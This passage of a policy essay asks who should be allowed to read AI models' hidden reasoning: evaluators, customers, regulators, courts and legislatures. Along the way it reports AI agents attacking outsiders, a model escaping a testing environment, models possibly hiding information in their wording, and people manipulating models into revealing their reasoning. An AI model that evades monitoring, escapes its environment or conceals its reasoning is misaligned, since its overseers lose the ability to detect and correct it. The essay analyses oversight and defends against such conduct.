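The academic tier could leak a great deal even if everyone in it were honest. Chen and colleagues want academics to use the raw text both to audit large models and to develop small ones. A university that trained a small model on this text and released its weights would pass on some of the larger model's ability without redistributing any of its reasoning. The developer could ban such training, but that would remove one of the proposal's intended benefits.

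Businesses would be hard to police. Chen and colleagues suggest outside audits, limits on the rate of requests, and digital watermarks that identify whose copy leaked. A company that broke the rules would lose access permanently and pay a fine of up to 200% of its licence fees. A company that had paid $50,000 in fees would be fined at most $100,000, and a competitor might be willing to pay that for good training data. Watermarks help most when the leaked text turns up somewhere, but a company can train on stolen reasoning without showing it to anyone. The developer would also have to check who its users were. Anthropic says distillers opened about 24,000 fraudulent accounts with it, and people willing to do that would presumably also falsely claim a university affiliation.

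Still, the tiers would admit many more kinds of reader than developers' current arrangements do. What those readers could tell the public would depend on who grants permission to redistribute. If the developer grants it, the developer could prevent a researcher from quoting an embarrassing passage, so researchers in the academic tier would need an explicit right to quote.

### Evaluators under contract

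Outside evaluators could not always see the reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had no access to o1's chain of thought when it tested the model for OpenAI. It asked o1 to summarise its reasoning instead, and OpenAI acknowledged in its report on the model that nobody knew whether those summaries were faithful.

Access has since improved. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the developers taking part in a pilot risk assessment by METR gave it raw reasoning from their internal models on agreed terms. Google DeepMind says it may share raw reasoning with outsiders when this is proportionate to a specific purpose.

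Each of these arrangements depends on the developer's consent. Apollo Research (2026) describes access as voluntary and calls reading the chain of thought a primary method for detecting whether a model has realised it is being tested.

Evaluators also need permission to talk about some of what they find. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outsiders could publish freely about tests they ran independently on a released model, but that results from testing before release were confidential or needed its approval. It also said it had the final say on what went into its own report. An evaluator who found a problem before release could therefore have no right to warn the public.

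METR has had more freedom with Anthropic. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) commented publicly on both the redactions and the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. After seeing non-public material, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic kept working with METR, which reviewed part of another of its risk reports in October. So an evaluator bound by confidentiality can disagree with a developer in public, though readers must trust the evaluator about evidence they can't see.

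### The September offers

The Hugging Face attack increased the pressure for closer inspection. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the behaviour, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine models while the company is still training and using them.

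In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, offered to host such evaluators and give them the same access as employees, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On 18 September a coalition of evaluation groups replied with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

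The letter requests the same access to systems and data as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. This would include raw reasoning wherever those employees can read it, although the letter doesn't mention the chain of thought by name.

OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before the findings are published. Such a delay makes good sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for an unflattering habit in a model's reasoning, where it would mostly protect the developer's reputation.

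On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the clearest terms on reading raw reasoning, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These terms meet some of the letter's conditions but fall well short of others.

| What the letter asks for | What Transluce gets at OpenAI |
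|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no pay that depends on their findings | Editorial control, subject to two restrictions on publication; no payment; OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends |
| Several organisations with different expertise | It is one of four |
| Public methods, findings and terms; a time-limited redaction process, only to protect critical interests; direct contact with the board | Public terms; redactions at OpenAI's request; an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
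| Protection against retaliation, including secure funding | No such protection in the published terms |
| The same access as senior staff who do similar work | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning; OpenAI decides on requests for more |

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The restriction is serious because an internal research model ran about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a tendency toward similar behavior in an internal model, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

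Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has negotiated a similar right, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, and one of their tasks is to find out whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert the company's controls.

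Apollo's staff can publish what they learn from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

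By December the scope was also causing friction. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

### Letting the auditor choose the sample

METR's agreement deals with a weakness in its Hugging Face investigation, where the transcripts OpenAI staff first selected covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that METR will set its own priorities and revise its searches as it goes. METR can sample saved versions of the model and records of its training and tests. OpenAI limited this first phase to its largest reinforcement-learning run.

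An auditor who can draw transcripts at random can estimate how common a behaviour is. If METR read 300 random transcripts from a run and found no intention to cheat, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the run's transcripts contained one (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The estimate would apply only to that run and to intentions the model wrote down. A sample picked by the developer would not support this estimate, even if the developer picked it honestly.

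Little of this reasoning is likely to reach competitors. Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's premises, on devices OpenAI provides, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Someone who later joined a rival might remember a clever design, but not the thousands of pages of reasoning a student model would train on. This may explain why Anthropic warns specifically that information about model architectures "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Fear of distillation is therefore a poor reason to deny evaluators access to the reasoning.

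It also doesn't explain why evaluators can quote so little. OpenAI allowed METR to quote thirty extracts verbatim in its public report on the Hugging Face attack, while the s1 researchers needed 1,000 complete examples to train their model. Even a few hundred short extracts would be a meagre training set. OpenAI may have had other secrets to protect, such as methods the text would have revealed, but that would be a reason to remove particular passages.

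### Publishing measurements instead of the text

A developer can also keep the reasoning hidden and publish measurements of it. Davies and Bearman compiled 21 possible disclosures and chose five based on what monitoring requires. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, people must be able to read that reasoning, and it must reflect what the model is doing. A monitor must then catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than it would from the model's actions alone.

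| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Late-parcel version |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Let a researcher read the reasoning and check whether the model needed to write down its count |
| Naturalness | Average legibility from 0 to 4, scored by an AI grader calibrated against people's ratings | See how easily a person can follow "Fri, Mon, Tue, Wed. Four" |
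| Faithfulness | Scores on several tests, before and after the later stages of training | Change "Four" to "Two" and see whether the model still gives the refund |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Count the unsupported guesses that the monitor misses |
| Uplift | The monitor's results with actions only, reasoning only, and both | Count how many more guesses the monitor catches when it can also read the reasoning |

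Faithfulness needs several tests because reasoning can mislead in different ways. A model may invent a justification for an answer it had already reached, which hint tests like Anthropic's can reveal. The text may also help the model compute an answer without describing the computation. Changing "Four" to "Two" in the reasoning tests whether the model relies on what the words mean. A model could also hide information in its choice of words. If its performance drops when testers reword the reasoning without changing the meaning, the model was relying on something in the exact wording besides its meaning.

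Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three received full marks for disclosure on one of the five indicators, uplift, and partial marks on the other four. The paper concludes that reporting all five is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator, but this is true only if partial reports count. A "partial" mark could mean that a developer used a single test, published the result only in a research paper, or shared summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text. Even the uplift results can't be compared between companies, because each used different tasks and metrics.

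These scores would give competitors almost nothing to train on, and anyone could read and discuss them. But the public would have to trust the developer that they were accurate. Davies and Bearman recognise this, and put access first because nobody can reproduce the other scores without the reasoning. They want embedded evaluators or an independent verification organisation to repeat their audit with more access than the public has.

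The indicators favour what developers are likely to accept, because two of the five selection criteria were how easily a developer could collect the information and how likely it was to agree to disclose it. Davies and Bearman mostly left out the causes of declining monitorability, such as training pressure on the reasoning, because outsiders often can't verify them and developers consider them commercially sensitive. That is realistic, but outsiders most needed to know about training pressure when Anthropic and OpenAI admitted that their graders had seen the reasoning. An embedded evaluator could help, and OpenAI has promised to give Apollo records of its training interventions.

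Redwood Research has proposed another figure, which outsiders would verify: the length of the longest computation a model can perform without producing readable intermediate steps. The public would learn how far a design like Astra's reduces the need for written reasoning, without rivals learning much about how OpenAI built it.

Davies and Bearman hope that publishing such figures would make a decline embarrassing enough for developers to avoid it. The evidence so far is discouraging. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor and drew much criticism, but released the model anyway.

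### Who chooses the readers?

Four assessors are clearly better than one, and OpenAI's four don't all use the same methods. Goodfire, for instance, will analyse the models' internal activity. But all four are working on alignment, safeguards or monitoring, so none is likely to look for the bias that a rejected job applicant's lawyer would look for, or to notice the missing field in the shop's order record.

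Evaluators from the same circle may also overlook the same things. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members as closely tied to industry and to effective altruism charities. One of its examples is a METR board member who had earlier been a founding adviser to Transluce. Because of such ties, agreement between METR and Transluce is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators would be. The ties don't make anyone's findings wrong, though, and some overlap is probably unavoidable in a field this small.

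All these groups also depend on the developer for their next invitation. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's standard for independent evaluation can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage over present findings. METR's experience partly supports this, since concern about future invitations influenced its Hugging Face report. But METR also criticised Anthropic's risk report and kept its access. An evaluator can reach a harsh conclusion and still soften how it describes the evidence, and the public can't detect that influence unless the evaluator admits it.

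Changing how evaluators are hired could reduce this dependence. A speaker quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A developer that agreed to continuous assessments would decide whether to invite an evaluator back less often than one offering six-week pilots.

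Delayed release would help people who are never invited to inspect the reasoning. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would limit how long redaction can take, but neither it nor the terms Transluce has published provide for releasing the redacted passages later. A developer could agree to release them once the model falls behind the frontier, so that other researchers could check the evidence behind a finding. It could release passages that were still dangerous only to qualified researchers.

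Davies and Bearman would count governments, accredited researchers, embedded evaluators and verification organisations as qualified. That is a much broader group than the four OpenAI chose, but someone has to accredit the researchers. If the developer does it, critics will still depend on the company they criticise. A group of universities or a public agency could accredit them instead, but without a legal duty to give them access, the developer could still refuse any of them.

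## Who should decide what stays hidden?

At present, the developer decides. It designs the API to give customers only a summary or an encrypted block, and its contract bars them from extracting more. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to try to extract protected reasoning through "unauthorized access, reverse engineering, or circumvention of safeguards". The ban applies whether they act for themselves or for someone else, and anyone who breaks it may lose access.

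OpenAI has discouraged such attempts from the beginning. In September 2024, days after launching o1, it emailed some users who had asked about the model's reasoning and told them to "halt this activity". PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* quotes a user who said that just using the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt triggered the warning.

OpenAI's current policy treats people who want to scrutinize its models the same as people who want to copy them. It allows customers to evaluate and benchmark the models but forbids "unsolicited safety testing", which it doesn't define. Panfilov and colleagues discovered that a summary misrepresented Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning only because they had recovered the hidden text. A researcher who did the same to an OpenAI model today would need OpenAI's permission. OpenAI decides whether to grant exceptions to specific partners, case by case, and also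 decides appeals from users who think it has enforced a rule wrongly.

### What trade secret law adds

In the United States, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily find it out. EU law has a similar test. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that a model's ordinary answers are unlikely to qualify, because anyone with an account can get them. Copyright is no more useful to a developer, because an AI system cannot be an author and distillation doesn't copy the developer's code.

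Hidden reasoning is a much better candidate for trade secret protection. In July 2026, Sokhansanj wrote that a trade secret claim would look different if distillers were getting "full nonpublic reasoning chains", but saw no evidence that they were. The operators of the campaign that OpenAI reported on 30 September tried to get those chains, though they did so by manipulating OpenAI's models, not by breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

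It is unclear whether a court would call tricking a model into repeating its reasoning theft. American law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret and reverse engineering as a proper one, and this trick somewhat resembles both. One recent lawsuit included a trade secret claim based on jailbreaking, but the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits. Under computer-fraud law, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough for liability since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, though using false accounts to get back in after a ban might be.

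Encrypting the reasoning strengthens a developer's legal position as well as its technical one, because a developer that sent the raw text to every customer without restriction could hardly claim the text was secret.

Trade secret law protects the owner against people who take or use a secret wrongfully. It doesn't entitle the owner to refuse a court, or a regulator with the power to demand the information. American law also gives employees immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who found evidence of a crime in a model's reasoning could take it to a prosecutor, though this immunity wouldn't cover giving it to a newspaper.

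### The developer, its customers and its industry

The best argument for leaving the decision to the developer is that it knows most about the risks. It knows which passages would reveal its training methods. The Frontier Model Forum notes that what a copier gains also depends partly on how many outputs it can collect. Unlike a customer asking for one transcript, the developer can sometimes tell whether a rival is collecting many others through different accounts.

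The objection is that the developer also benefits from secrecy in ways unrelated to security. Hidden reasoning can't embarrass the developer, contradict its safety claims or help a customer prove that its model was at fault. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons explains a particular refusal to disclose reasoning. A developer could withhold too much even if it is entirely right about the risk of distillation.

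Customers have a strong claim to the reasoning from their own conversations. The online shop pays for the text, supplied most of the information in it, and has the best chance of recognising that "Record doesn't give the delivery type" points to a missing field. O'Shei adds that when software takes actions, seeing its reasoning is often what lets a customer stop it before it does something destructive.

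However, someone trying to copy a model can also be a customer. If every account could request the raw reasoning from ten conversations a month, an operation with 24,000 fraudulent accounts, the number Anthropic reported in February, could collect 240,000 examples a month. The s1 researchers needed only 1,000. Customers would therefore have to verify their identity, and perhaps document a fault, before they had a right to the reasoning from their own conversations. Someone other than the developer would have to settle disputes about whether they had met these conditions.

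An industry body could help where no company wants to act alone. If it required every large developer to give researchers the same access, none would lose business by doing so. Developers already cooperate to keep their models' reasoning from leaking, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now advises them to agree with their partners on common standards for penalising offenders.

Letting the same companies agree on what customers may see would be risky. DeepSeek put pressure on its American competitors to be more open by showing R1's reasoning in 2025, and a joint policy could remove that kind of pressure. An agreement among competitors to withhold something customers want might also break competition law. An industry body is better suited to setting a common format for reasoning records, or common tests of monitorability, than to deciding who may read the reasoning.

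### What European regulators can demand

A regulator can read secret material without publishing it and compare one company's practices with another's. The EU has gone furthest toward this kind of oversight. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 or by other means.

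Most of what matters for hidden reasoning is in the code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

| Stage | What a developer that signs the code must provide | Who receives it | Does it include raw reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | A Model Report on the model's risks, the safeguards and the case for releasing it, with sample inputs and outputs from evaluations | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Possibly, in the samples |
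| Testing | Evaluations by independent outsiders, with some exemptions | The evaluators | When the evaluation calls for it |
| After release | Free access to the most capable version on the market | An adequate number of independent evaluators | Yes, where chains of thought are available |
| After a serious incident | A report on what happened and why | The AI Office | Only if the developer includes it |

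The Model Report must also cover anything that affects how well safeguards work, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. The report must describe new architectures that markedly improve a model's capabilities or efficiency. As Constantin observed during the argument over GPT-6 Astra, Europe has thus turned the 2025 request for developers to report on monitorability into a required filing with a named recipient, the AI Office. But developers publish only a summary of the report, and can leave out commercially sensitive information.

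According to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, the report also includes external evaluations. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a developer can forgo outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Similarity depends partly on benchmark performance, which is a rather weak guide to how a model reasons. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra within a few months of each other, but the two models differed enormously in their ability to control their reasoning.

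The duty to give outside evaluators access after release is the closest thing in these rules to a right to read raw reasoning. The terms protect evaluators fairly well, since a developer may not retaliate against them for responsible testing and normally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days. The developer still writes the selection criteria, though it must publish them. A rejected researcher can complain to the AI Office but has no personal right to read the reasoning. The duty covers only models on the market, so it would not have given evaluators access to the internal research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

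Customers get nothing from these provisions. The code mentions making chain-of-thought reasoning more transparent, but only as one example of a mitigation that a developer might choose, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) shows.

The Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code. The Act doesn't mention raw reasoning, but a regulator that can request source code can very probably request reasoning too. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

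The main objection to relying on a regulator is that it may not know what to ask for. Officials who have never seen a developer's internal systems could easily mistake an incomplete set of transcripts, like the one METR's investigators first received from OpenAI, for the full set. They must also keep trade secrets confidential, so the public would be trusting the regulator's judgement instead of the company's.

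### American reporting laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks it is far from clear that the Hugging Face breach met those laws' definitions of the term.

Part of the difficulty is evidence. California's definition of a reportable incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deciding whether an agent deceived anyone requires working out what it was trying to do, and METR's investigators relied heavily on raw reasoning for this. A developer may therefore have to read the reasoning to find out whether it must file a report, but the state officials who receive the report have no matching right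 to check the reasoning.

LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require a report but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. This matters especially for reasoning that OpenAI doesn't store, because nobody can read it again once the customer deletes the encrypted block. The EU code, by contrast, has developers keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years.

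Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. The law firm Akerman describes it as combining disclosures with checks by private third parties, because the state may lack the expertise to do the checks itself. The auditors look at whether a developer follows its own policies. An auditor would have a good reason to ask for some of a model's reasoning if the developer had a policy of monitoring it for signs of sabotage, and less reason otherwise.

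OpenAI told the European AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the EU timetable, which gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A company can meet those deadlines with a short description, but searching thousands of transcripts properly would take much longer, so an early report can't replace later access to the reasoning.

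### What courts can order

The most useful precedent for settling disputes over secrecy is an Austrian case about credit scoring. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated the customer's credit as too poor. The customer asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached that result, and the agency resisted, citing trade secrecy.

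In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice ruled that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. A national law can't replace that weighing with an automatic rule in favor of secrecy.

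This procedure would suit disputes over reasoning well. A developer could object to disclosing a transcript, but it would have to hand over the unredacted text and let someone else decide. But the ruling does not give people a right to read a chain of thought. The Court said that people need a concise explanation they can understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell them how far different personal data would have changed the result. Raw reasoning would often fail this test, but it would be useful to the judge, who could compare it with the company's explanation.

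The right also applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An AI tool's rejection of a job application without human involvement would probably qualify, while a refusal to refund a delivery charge almost certainly would not. But the duty to explain usually falls on the employer, which may have received the tool's reasoning in encrypted form. A court could order the employer to produce the encrypted reasoning, but reading it would require the developer's cooperation or an order against the developer. The ruling didn't have to address a case in which a company couldn't read the record of its own decision.

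American courts can obtain secret material through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. A judge can allow only the lawyers and their experts to see a trade secret. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The order covered what users typed and what ChatGPT answered. No court appears to have ordered a developer to hand over the raw reasoning of a commercial model, although the ordinary rules would allow it if the reasoning was relevant and the request proportionate.

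Courts are independent of both sides and can compel disclosure. But they act late, and only when somebody sues. The online shop is unlikely to sue over some delivery charges, and somebody has to suspect a fault before a judge can order anyone to look for it. Courts are much better at deciding who reads the reasoning from a particular incident than at arranging continuing scrutiny of a model.

### What legislatures are considering

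Only a legislature can create a general right of access where none exists, and it can weigh interests that a company or a judge might not. But legislatures are slow. Astra was released six months after OpenAI's reassuring results on controllability in March, and Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, described three American proposals then under discussion: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations. Apollo Research's test of o1 showed that an evaluation need not involve raw reasoning, so whether the regulator saw any would depend largely on what it could insist on seeing. The SAFE AI draft would go furthest, by placing government evaluators inside the companies. It would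 also make developers liable when their models harmed third parties in unintended ways, which would give the victims' lawyers a reason to demand the reasoning in discovery. All three proposals work mainly by informing the government, rather than by letting customers or independent researchers read the reasoning.

A different bill would give more weight to the developers' own rules. CNAS reports that the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously on 22 April 2026. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. OpenAI says it supports legislation of this kind.

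The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that federal sanctions should not depend on whether someone broke a company's terms of service. This objection is especially strong for hidden reasoning. OpenAI can change its usage policies whenever it likes, as it did in October. If breaching them could lead to sanctions, a private company would in effect write part of the law on what outsiders may investigate. The think tank also wants explicit protection for security research and a public summary of the evidence against each organisation on the list, since the accusations would probably come from AI companies. It has separately warned that a badly drafted law could apply to ordinary academic benchmarking.

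A better bill would punish fraud and the evasion of bans, as Sokhansanj recommends. It would also protect researchers who extract a limited amount of reasoning to test a safety claim and who report the weakness responsibly. Someone trying to copy a model could pose as a researcher, but requiring researchers to register before they start and to store the extracted text securely would make that harder.

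### Accountability and public evidence

O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up the ability to scrutinise their models in order to make them more capable. They wrote in November 2026, after models from several companies had attacked outsiders that summer. Besides the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's Gemini had broken out of a third party's testing environment and hacked several companies.

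The concern about AI whose behaviour people cannot follow extends naturally to reasoning that exists but that outsiders may not read. Someone whose systems an agent has damaged gains nothing from a clear record they can't see in the developer's files. Legal responsibility often depends on what someone knew or intended. A model isn't a legal person, so a court would mostly ask what its developer knew or should have known. Transcripts from earlier runs might show that agents had been writing for weeks about going outside their permitted targets. A developer that controls those transcripts controls much of the evidence against itself. This seems to me the strongest reason not to leave the final decision to developers.

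If lawyers can quote a model's reasoning in court, developers have one more motive to train the model so that its reasoning looks innocent, or to keep as little of that reasoning as possible. A right to see the reasoning would therefore work only if developers also had to preserve it and someone independent checked how they train the model.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader case for publication. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, thinks it is too early to talk mainly about verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants much more concrete evidence about whether AI systems might escape human control, published in enough detail for other scientists to draw their own conclusions.

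Cotra expects three groups to benefit. Companies would learn from one another's methods, which they rarely do in private because sharing details with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. Outside scientists, who would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from moving fast, could help set safety standards. And everyone could judge whether the evaluators had done a good job, though they would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying.

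Developers will find the benefit to competitors hardest to accept, since what helps a rival make its model safer may also help it make its model better. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property, and notes that METR itself published its methods for the Hugging Face report but not its prompts or code. The argument is therefore for a strong presumption of openness, which doesn't require anyone to publish every transcript.

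The security case for restricting access to reasoning is strongest for bulk publication. OpenAI's hacking tests support it, and biology raises the same worry, because an ability that helps researchers could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A developer can release withheld reasoning later, but nobody can take it back once it is public. This is a good reason to delay publication when the danger is serious and the evidence is unclear.

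The danger that distillation could spread harmful abilities is a much stronger reason to hide a model's reasoning than to let the developer judge that danger alone. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, should study how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities, whether open-weight models already offer as much, and which kinds of access matter most. OpenAI has answered part of this with its own models, tests and charts, so the developer currently both sets the restrictions and supplies the evidence for them. A public body could repeat the work and set the restrictions based on its findings.

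### Dividing the decision

No candidate is good at every part of the job, and the parts can be separated.

| Decision | Who should make it | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Which passages are dangerous or reveal trade secrets | The developer, giving reasons for each type of redaction | A regulator that can read the full text |
| Which outsiders may read a current model's reasoning | A regulator, or an accrediting body independent of developers | A court |
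| Whether a customer gets the reasoning behind a documented fault | The developer, by a fixed deadline | The regulator |
| What evidence developers must keep, and when secrecy ends | The legislature | A later legislature |
| How to format records and measure monitorability | An industry body, with outside researchers | The regulator |

In the late-parcel case, the shop would show that its assistant had refunded an express order and ask for the reasoning from that conversation. The developer could remove its own hidden instructions and anything that revealed how it trained the model. It would have little basis for removing the line about the missing delivery type, and the regulator could restore that line if the developer removed it.

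This would cost money, and complaints about minor faults could overwhelm a small regulator. It could decide a few typical cases and publish the decisions, so that developers and customers could settle most of the others themselves. A harder problem is that a developer based in one country sells in many. The European Commission can already demand a great deal from an American company that wants to sell in Europe, but a researcher in California can't use the Commission's powers. Unless American law changes, outsiders there will continue to depend on invitations like those OpenAI gave its four assessors in November.
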